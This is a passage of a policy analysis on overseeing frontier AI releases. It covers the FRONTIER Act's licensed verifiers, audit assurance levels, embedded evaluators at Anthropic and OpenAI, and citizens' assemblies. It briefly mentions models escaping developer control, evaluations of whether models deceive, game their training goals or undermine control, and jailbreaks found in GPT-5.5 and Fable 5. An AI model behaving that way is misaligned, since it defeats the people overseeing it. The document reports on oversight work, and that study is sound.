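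The yearly auditor checks whether a company did what its framework promised, while an IVO has the harder job of judging whether those promises were good enough. King compares the two jobs to grading an essay, where a professor can see at a glance that it answers the question but needs much longer to decide whether its argument is sound.

A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, so Google DeepMind would count together with Google. But a developer must pass both thresholds to need an IVO. King points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and still not need one. He would apply the rule to any company that passed either threshold. He would also let Commerce lower the compute threshold, which the bill only allows it to raise.

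Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, defended the narrow coverage in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He said it would spare startups red tape and reach only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. IVOs would therefore have very few customers, which affects how they would compete.

### How an IVO would get and lose its license

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to license IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan with its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and its procedure for prescribing fixes and checking that the developer made them. It would also have to explain how its methods would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels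 of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified failed to meet the bill's safety standard. It could keep the license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then did not make.

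This gives IVOs a reason to put their doubts in writing. An IVO that reported a weakness and was ignored could keep its license, while one that stayed quiet to please a client could lose it. But an IVO could also protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for officials to tell which warnings mattered.

Developers would have to give their IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. They could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The report would go to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording after seeing a finished version. IVOs would have stronger rights than CAISI has under its voluntary agreements,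 and those rights would also cover models that a company uses only internally. If the system had existed in February 2026, Anthropic's IVO could have examined Mythos Preview while only staff were using it.

### The standard for acceptable risk

An IVO would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

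A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Thousands of separate small frauds would not count, even if they caused more than $1 billion in total damage.

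A model can pass the comparison of benefits and risks even if its developer has skipped a safeguard worth its cost. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that does $20 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $200 million a year. If the model is worth $5 billion a year to its users, its benefits are 25 times that loss. Now suppose a further safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the chance of an attack. It would save an expected $100 million a year, so it is worth buying, but the model already meets the standard without it. A stricter test would require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost.

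The definition also gives no method for weighing deaths against economic gains, and it does not specify whether a developer's own profit counts as a benefit. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Even the dispute over Fable 5 would not have been clearly settled by the bill. Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could do the same things. The bill counts help with a cyberweapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which seems to favor Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Under that clause, Anthropic could not defend itself by showing that a rival's model gave the same answer.

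### A report and an emergency

Suppose the system is running in 2029 and an IVO delivers a report on March 1. The IVO has found that the developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak, and it recommends changes. The developer has 14 days, until March 15, to describe in writing what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has seven days, until March 22, to give its opinion on whether that is adequate. By March 31, 30 days after receiving the report, the developer must send Commerce a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and must publish a redacted copy of the report.

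If the IVO considers the response inadequate, Commerce has that opinion on file, but the model stays on the market. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a reporting deadline or breaking its own framework, but no clause expressly makes rejecting the IVO's recommendations a violation. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, though the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs themselves.

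Now suppose the IVO discovers on March 8 that the model can attack a power grid without human direction, and concludes that a catastrophe is imminent. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and no later than March 11. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model, including its development or its use inside the company. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close to allow it.

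If the Secretary serves the provisional order on March 12, it can last 45 days, until April 26. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. A developer that applied on March 22 would get its answer by April 21, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. Anyone who willfully violates an order risks up to ten years in prison.

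This procedure would fix much of what went wrong in June 2026. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for ending the order, and lift it once the developer met them. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. Congress would get a copy within three days. The bill also makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Thomas's plan for an SRO had no such limit on export controls.

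An administration could still get around that limit by giving another reason, such as foreign policy. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would also conduct the hearing, and until there was a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Fable 5 was restricted for 18 days, so a similar dispute could end before any judge looked at the evidence. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never see the reasons.

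### Release without approval

In this example, the IVO investigates, reports and refers the case to the Secretary, but only the Secretary can stop the model. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond.

The bill before the US House of Representatives leaves the release decision to the developer and does not require an IVO's approval. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or at the time of release. A large developer must also have paid a fee and have a current registration, which consists mainly of its name, addresses, owners and contacts. Its safety framework must explain how it reviews risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally.

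IVO reports might not arrive in time to influence that decision. An IVO chooses how often to report but must do so at least every six months. If it reported in March and the developer released a new model in April, the next routine report might not come until September. The IVO would have to send an extra report within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer held, and Commerce could order a special assessment at any time, but the model could remain on sale during both.

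A second gap is that a model could fail the standard without posing an imminent danger. If an IVO concluded that a model's risks outweighed its benefits but no catastrophe was "present or impending", the bill's definition of imminent, it could report that conclusion, but the Secretary's emergency power would not apply. The developer would face bad publicity and, if the model later did harm, lawyers could use the warning against it in court. A cautious company would probably yield to these pressures, but one losing ground to a rival might not.

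States could not close these gaps, because the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers in areas that include third-party verification of catastrophic risk. This specifically covers any state requirement for certification as a condition of release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws this provision targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and apply general laws. A voluntary IVO scheme like Fathom's would probably also be allowed, since it imposes no obligation.

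ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill lets AI companies do the cost-benefit analysis for their own high-risk models. ARI's president, Brad Carson, credits the sponsors for including the power to halt deployment but argues that developers have too strong an incentive to release. The developer would make the initial decision, as ARI says, but the IVO would check the developer's reasoning afterward.

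The best reply to ARI is that useful models reach people without delay, and officials can still suspend a model running on the company's own servers once an IVO finds a serious danger. This reply fails for open-weight models, and the bill has no stricter procedure for them. It lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that may call for a new risk assessment, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the result.

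### Third Way's pass before release

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes the step that the bill omits. Before every frontier launch, someone independent would have to decide whether the model is safe to release. A model that failed could not be released to the public. Any block would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, much as they did with Mythos Preview.

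Mike Sexton considers two candidates for the job. CAISI could more easily consider classified information, and its authority would fit well with the Commerce Department's existing export controls. But government agencies can be slow, and a White House could use its power over releases for reasons other than safety. IVOs might be faster and harder for politicians to direct. But developers would pay them, which creates a risk of rubber-stamping, and as private companies, IVOs would find it more cumbersome to get classified material. Sexton does not choose between the two, but he insists that either option needs a well-funded CAISI, with at least $100 million a year instead of its present $15 million.

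Sexton also criticizes the FRONTIER Act for leaving the power to block a model with the Secretary, which delays enforcement and exposes it to politics. Giving that power to IVOs would solve this problem, but a developer that failed with one IVO would then have a strong reason to try another. Under the bill, developers gain little by shopping around for a favorable IVO, because they can release a model whatever the IVO concludes. The memo doesn't provide two things a workable version would need, which are a rule that one IVO's refusal binds the others and someone to settle disagreements between them.

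### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Competition improves a service when the customer wants it to be good. The bill lets each developer choose its IVO, and a developer may want one that is easy to satisfy as well as competent and quick. King argues that IVOs would build up a track record and that no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. He is probably right about incompetence, but an IVO can also be slow because it is thorough, and it would lose business for that too.

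A track record is weak evidence of how well an IVO prevents rare disasters. If a lenient IVO's client has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the IVO has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. A stricter rival would also have a clean record, but it would charge more and annoy its clients more. Only a handful of developers are in the top tier, so losing one client could also cost an IVO a large share of its income. The bill doesn't stop a developer from changing IVOs after an unfavorable report, although Commerce could add a rule against it.

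King's main answer is that an IVO doing biased or shoddy work would lose its license. The bill would help Commerce catch such an IVO before a disaster, because the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If one IVO approved a developer's cyber safeguards and a second got through them in a day, officials would have good evidence against the first. An IVO that expected such checks would risk its license by going easy on a client. Legislators could strengthen the threat by requiring some repeat assessments at random.

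But officials have to be able to judge which IVO was right. The bill creates the new office but authorizes no money for it beyond fees that cover the cost of registration. It does not mention CAISI, which the earlier draft would have placed in the IVO system with $100 million a year. King wants Congress to fund CAISI anyway, so it can supply shared testing methods to government and industry. Without that kind of support, the Under Secretary would depend on the IVOs for the knowledge needed to supervise them.

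The conflict-of-interest rules are also unfinished. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. For IVOs, it tells Commerce to write rules on conflicts and funding. Experiments on who pays the auditor suggest that those rules would matter a great deal. The bill would also shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed.

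### How long the market would take to form

No IVO has a federal license yet. ARI warns that this market will take years to set up, and the bill's deadlines support the warning. If the act had become law on the day it was introduced, Commerce would have had 180 days, until January 19, 2027, to write the licensing rules. Developers must retain an IVO starting a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client. If Commerce had finished the rules on the last day and licensed such an IVO immediately, the duty would have begun in January 2028, and the first routine report could have come as late as that July. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, so a difficult application could push these dates back.

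The preemption of state law would take effect immediately and have no end date. ARI objects to both, because states would be unable to add protections for years while the federal system was being built. King thinks the preemption is well judged because it covers only a few frontier-safety topics and leaves states free to regulate most uses of AI. That answers the complaint about scope but not the one about timing. Congress could address the timing by starting the preemption when the first IVO reports arrive.

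King expects the bill to create a market for verification that draws in former engineers from the leading AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and experts from government AI safety institutes. This is plausible, because some of the richest companies in the world would be legally required to buy the service. IVOs could also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while staying responsible for the whole, so a small organization with deep knowledge of biological risks could contribute without learning to do the rest.

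Licensing rules that demand independence from the industry could exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models. A former OpenAI engineer who holds OpenAI shares may be an excellent tester but have an obvious conflict of interest. Commerce would have to decide how long someone must have been out of the industry and whether selling their shares is enough. Strict rules would reduce the number of IVOs and delay the start of verification.

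A slow start could leave the industry with a single licensed IVO. One license would start the deadline running for every very large developer, even if that IVO could serve only one of them. The IVO would be a monopoly with the faults of an SRO but without an SRO's public board. Commerce would hesitate to revoke its license, since developers would have nobody else to hire. The bill would at least alert Congress to the lack of competition, because it requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

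### Prospects in Congress

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

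If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported in November that the party was preparing many new bills on AI and data centers, so an IVO bill would have competition. Democrats could use a new draft to narrow the preemption or require models to pass verification before release. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

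## Outside auditors who inform the decision but do not make it

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that judged a model too risky could usually do no more than report it. Some people would limit outsiders to that role on purpose. Independent experts would check a developer's claims about its models and publish their findings. The developer would then decide whether to release a model, and would bear the consequences.

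One argument for leaving the decision with the developer is that it keeps responsibility clear, because the developer cannot point to an outside body's approval if its model does harm. Another is that audits can continue after a launch, whereas if every launch needed approval, a shortage of examiners would delay every company.

Auditors may also work better without a veto. The power to stop a product worth billions of dollars would attract lobbying and lawsuits, and a developer's staff would be more guarded with auditors who held it than with auditors who could only write a report. Auditors without a veto can also report a moderate concern as moderate, because they don't have to decide whether it justifies stopping a launch. The drawback is that the developer can read the report and release the model anyway.

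California's SB 53 takes a similar approach, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. This gives lawmakers evidence for later rules and lets them wait to set the details while the technology is changing so quickly.

### What auditors would examine

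*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as verifying what a developer says about safety and security, and judging its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organizations that test frontier models and would gain work if such audits became normal.

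The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including internal use, computing hardware and how executives make safety decisions, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. Such an audit could establish whether a company had followed its own release procedure, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

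Auditors would need to interview staff and examine the model's internals, its training processes, and the company's records on governance and computing use. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted version or a summary.

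An audit proves less when the auditors have to take more on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much was taken on trust. If a developer claims that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, an audit at each level would support a different conclusion about that claim.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could conclude about the 99% claim |
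|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The figure holds for the version the company supplied, if its information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The figure also fits the company's internal records, and the auditors know of the main ways around the safeguards, such as unprotected versions that staff use |
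| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of systems, processes and risks | The figure holds across the company's operations, with little left to take on trust |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception | The company has not hidden a model or falsified records in a way that would make the claim misleading |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the most rigorous practice when they wrote. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for both technical and organizational reasons. For now, a clean report depends on the company being fairly honest. Such an audit may be good enough for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but it would not catch one determined to hide a problem before a valuable launch.

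Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, in addition to periodic deep assessments and continuous automated monitoring.

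Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US listed companies. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asked who audits the auditors under the White House accord. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance services, so stricter oversight of auditors could bring it business.

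### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, would give a government tester, CAISI, the same limited role. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a launch. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

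CAISI would work to a deadline set by law. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers could also share the model with other testers before or during the review, because OpenAI did not want "a single institutional gatekeeper".

Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following their safety frameworks. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine what pre-release tests can miss, including powerful models used internally and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties, and they would get no blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

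OpenAI also wrote that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Under its blueprint, however, the government would mainly decide what companies must test and disclose. A developer would have to explain why the remaining risks were "appropriately managed", and would judge that explanation itself unless a later law set a limit.

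The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked what it would take to make the blueprint work. Its main worry was that Congress could override state AI laws at once, while the evaluation methods and certified assessors that would replace them would take years to develop. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint does not define "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term.

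The institute also pointed out that the deadline makes the testing requirement depend on CAISI's capacity. If three developers submitted models in the same week and CAISI had the staff to test only one, the other two could release theirs untested. A developer could also gain by being slow to grant access or answer questions, since the blueprint makes no exception for delays that the developer causes. Congress could fix this by pausing the deadline whenever CAISI was waiting for the developer, but only a larger budget would solve the staffing problem.

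The institute added that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Either way, it thought liability would do the most to ensure that breaching the other duties had consequences, and OpenAI had covered liability in a single principle.

### Standards and auditors on the accounting model

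Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, has a different reason for keeping the decision inside the company. He writes that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, so an official who could veto releases would effectively be a White House employee. He also thinks companies have already built much of what a regulator would want. Microsoft, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases through its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019. In one case, it refused to let a customer put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

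Gadinis argues that companies lack an independent check on whether they follow these procedures. He does not trust corporate structure alone, and cites OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive and failed when it tried. He wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to verify that each developer meets it.

His model for the standard-setter is international accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write standards, and for about 25 years the profession ran it. The SEC would not recognize the committee's standards until the committee reformed. In 2001 the members of its new board gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the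 board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

This would give AI auditors something firmer to check than promises each company wrote for itself, and a president could not easily rewrite it. But the accountants reformed because the SEC had something they wanted. Securities law also requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, so they cannot decline the audit. Gadinis's proposal would need similar pressure from a legislature, a stock exchange or large customers. Otherwise, the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

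### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers set the terms of outside assessment at first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, described it as a complement to their own testing. Assessors could confirm that a company had done its tests properly and drawn sound conclusions, or check the results with their own methods. Developers would bring them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This would also let a company call the assessors in late and show them little.

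Outside auditors often saw only the finished model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally. Tests of the final version could not have caught an incident this year involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

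In September the heads of several leading companies endorsed the idea. More than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on companies to use several organizations with different expertise. Developers could not own these evaluators or base their pay on what they find. The evaluators would keep full editorial control and disclose the terms they work under.

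Anthropic has gone furthest so far. In October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some would help malicious actors or competitors. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic might be less willing to be this open if METR could stop a launch.

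METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot block them, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

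Those redactions can matter a great deal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a report, published by METR on November 5, from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Beginning in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

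A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing material. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply it because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers can still rely on METR's reputation, and in this case Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings. If the two had disagreed about whether a model was safe to release, the public would have had to judge mostly by which of them it trusted more.

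Even so, METR told the public something it would not otherwise have learned. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in an unpublished version of its report and allowed that the figure might exceed two. METR calculated from that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company is less likely to slant its public statements if someone outside can read both versions.

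OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its training goals.

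The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Delay is the more serious problem for a release decision, because a warning published after launch cannot affect that decision. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI can narrow its offer because it grants the access voluntarily, and Anthropic could do the same.

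Under the White House accord, outside auditors still do not decide whether a model is released. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The six signatories have promised that by December 31 they will hire auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce timetables for technical controls. Stan reported that they also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31. The committee would review whether the company was keeping its commitments, but would not decide whether a particular model should be released.

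### How a finding could change a release

A board committee could still be the quickest way for an auditor to affect a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the power to delay a launch, but it depends on company leaders for its briefings. If auditors sent their full report directly to the committee before each major release, its members could act on evidence that executives had not selected, and could not easily claim later that nobody had warned them. This would need no new law, but it would not make the directors neutral.

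Customers can refuse to buy, and the US government is a large enough customer for its refusal to matter. Brundage and colleagues want it to require audits in its contracts, with stricter demands in fields such as health and defense. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems on government devices unless those systems had been through a recognized safety evaluation. As worded, the ban applies only to unevaluated systems, so a model with a poor evaluation might still qualify unless agencies also required a good result.

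An insurer has a financial reason to want an honest audit, because it pays when things go wrong. It could charge more for a model with weak safeguards or refuse to cover it, as insurers do in other industries. It is often unclear, however, whether a policy covers harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks and to make explicit cover a condition of public contracts. Even then, a very rich developer might prefer to pay for its own losses, and no insurer could cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

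Investors could also use audit findings, by lowering the price they will pay for a company's shares or by pressing its directors. They would probably respond most to risks that could cost the company money. An investor may also lose more from a late launch than from a small chance of disaster, so investors could as easily push for release as for delay.

Courts act after the harm is done, but the prospect of a lawsuit can influence the release decision. A written warning from an auditor is strong evidence that a developer knew about a danger, which gives the developer a reason to fix the fault before launch. Unless the law requires the audit and protects its contents, the developer also has a reason to keep auditors away from awkward subjects or make heavy use of its redaction rights.

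Outsiders without a veto have sometimes changed a release. Before Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, it consulted more than thirty experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights, and Gadinis reports that their advice shaped the release. But DeepMind chose the experts, and AlphaFold was a specialized scientific tool. A company might be less willing to listen when a rival is about to launch a competing general-purpose model.

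Gadinis also mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch. It found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, and published the result. He does not report whether OpenAI delayed or changed the launch in response.

GPT-5.6 is a clearer example among frontier models. CAISI had no formal power to block it, yet Altman credited the exchanges during its testing with "many changes" before general release. But during the tests the White House was approving customers one by one, so OpenAI had a strong reason to satisfy the testers quickly. The Amazon researchers who reported the Fable 5 jailbreak had no veto either. The model came off the market because the Commerce Department acted on their finding.

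## Citizens' assemblies and independent expert panels

Standards bodies, licensed verifiers and auditors would all depend on the industry or the government for their authority. Other proposals would draw authority from the public, through randomly chosen citizens, or from science, through panels of experts. An article in Just Security calls for a "third way", independent of governments and corporations, in which oversight boards, watchdogs, academic labs and "user councils" would together act as counterweights.

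### A global citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, published the most ambitious of these proposals on September 23. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) begins by noting that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed earlier that month that frontier development was moving too fast. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues anyway because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

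They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country gets by racing on. A player who trusts the others does best by cooperating, unlike in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting whatever the others do.

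Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing on is worth 6, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The company should slow down only if it sees more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will too. That condition is hard to meet, because even if each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 59%. If a government values a lead over its rival more than a shared slowdown, it is not in a stag hunt, and it will keep racing even if it trusts its rival to slow down.

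Landemore and Tang think trust requires verification and a witness that every side believes. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to admit could do the verification. But the labs would hire them and define the risk thresholds they applied, so their findings could not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

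*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed choosing members by lot for a global assembly and for local ones, and cited the European Union's panels of 200 citizens as a precedent. Organizers usually invite a large random sample of people, then draw a group from those who accept so that it matches the population in age, sex, education and region. A company cannot easily plant its allies in a group chosen this way, and members do not face reelection. But most people decline the invitation, so those who accept may care more about the subject than those who decline.

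A global assembly of 200 people, with seats allocated by population, would have about 35 members each from India and China and about eight from the United States. The American government would be unlikely to let such a body set limits for American companies. Giving Americans more seats would make the assembly easier for Washington to accept but harder for other countries.

Members of citizens' assemblies normally hear from scientists, companies and campaigners, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups before voting. Whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence, so organizers often appoint an advisory group whose members hold opposing views to do it. In an assembly on frontier AI, the most important speakers would probably be the evaluators, since they would have tested the models.

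Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, proposes a three-tier plan. In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. In the second, people would discuss these questions with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third and slowest tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore would like the United Nations to convene the global assembly.

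The resulting constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it, and governments that ignored it would lose standing. Landemore also expects holdouts to risk exclusion from joint safety research and favorable chip supplies, although only governments and companies could impose those penalties. She concedes that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily. The constitution could influence laws and standards over the years, but it could not stop an imminent model release.

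The first tier also has a neutrality problem. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that frontier models often have more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. These models would also be summarizing the public's instructions to the companies that make them. She suggests having several models debate each other, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

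### Limits set in advance

A citizens' assembly could affect the release of AI models without judging each one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are suited to questions about values and acceptable risk but poorly suited to technical diagnosis, because members lack the time and expertise and often cannot see sensitive information. An assembly could set limits on what officials may do before an emergency and review afterward whether they had acted legitimately.

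Months before the Fable 5 dispute, for example, an assembly could have decided how much extra danger would justify cutting off every user, and whether the government had to publish its reasons. It could not have determined whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. An assembly could also decide how to weigh deaths against economic gains, which the FRONTIER Act leaves open. Ordinary citizens have as good a claim to decide that as engineers or economists.

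The people who apply an assembly's limits would still have a lot of discretion. If the assembly ruled out models that give "serious help" to terrorists, a tester would have to decide what counts as serious. A precise limit, such as a maximum score on a particular test, would leave less room for interpretation but would go out of date sooner.

Landemore cites Ireland and France as evidence that national assemblies work. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalizing abortion in far more cases than most politicians had been willing to propose. Voters approved the necessary constitutional change the next year by about two to one. In France, 150 citizens spent nine months on proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and the government and parliament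 weakened many others.

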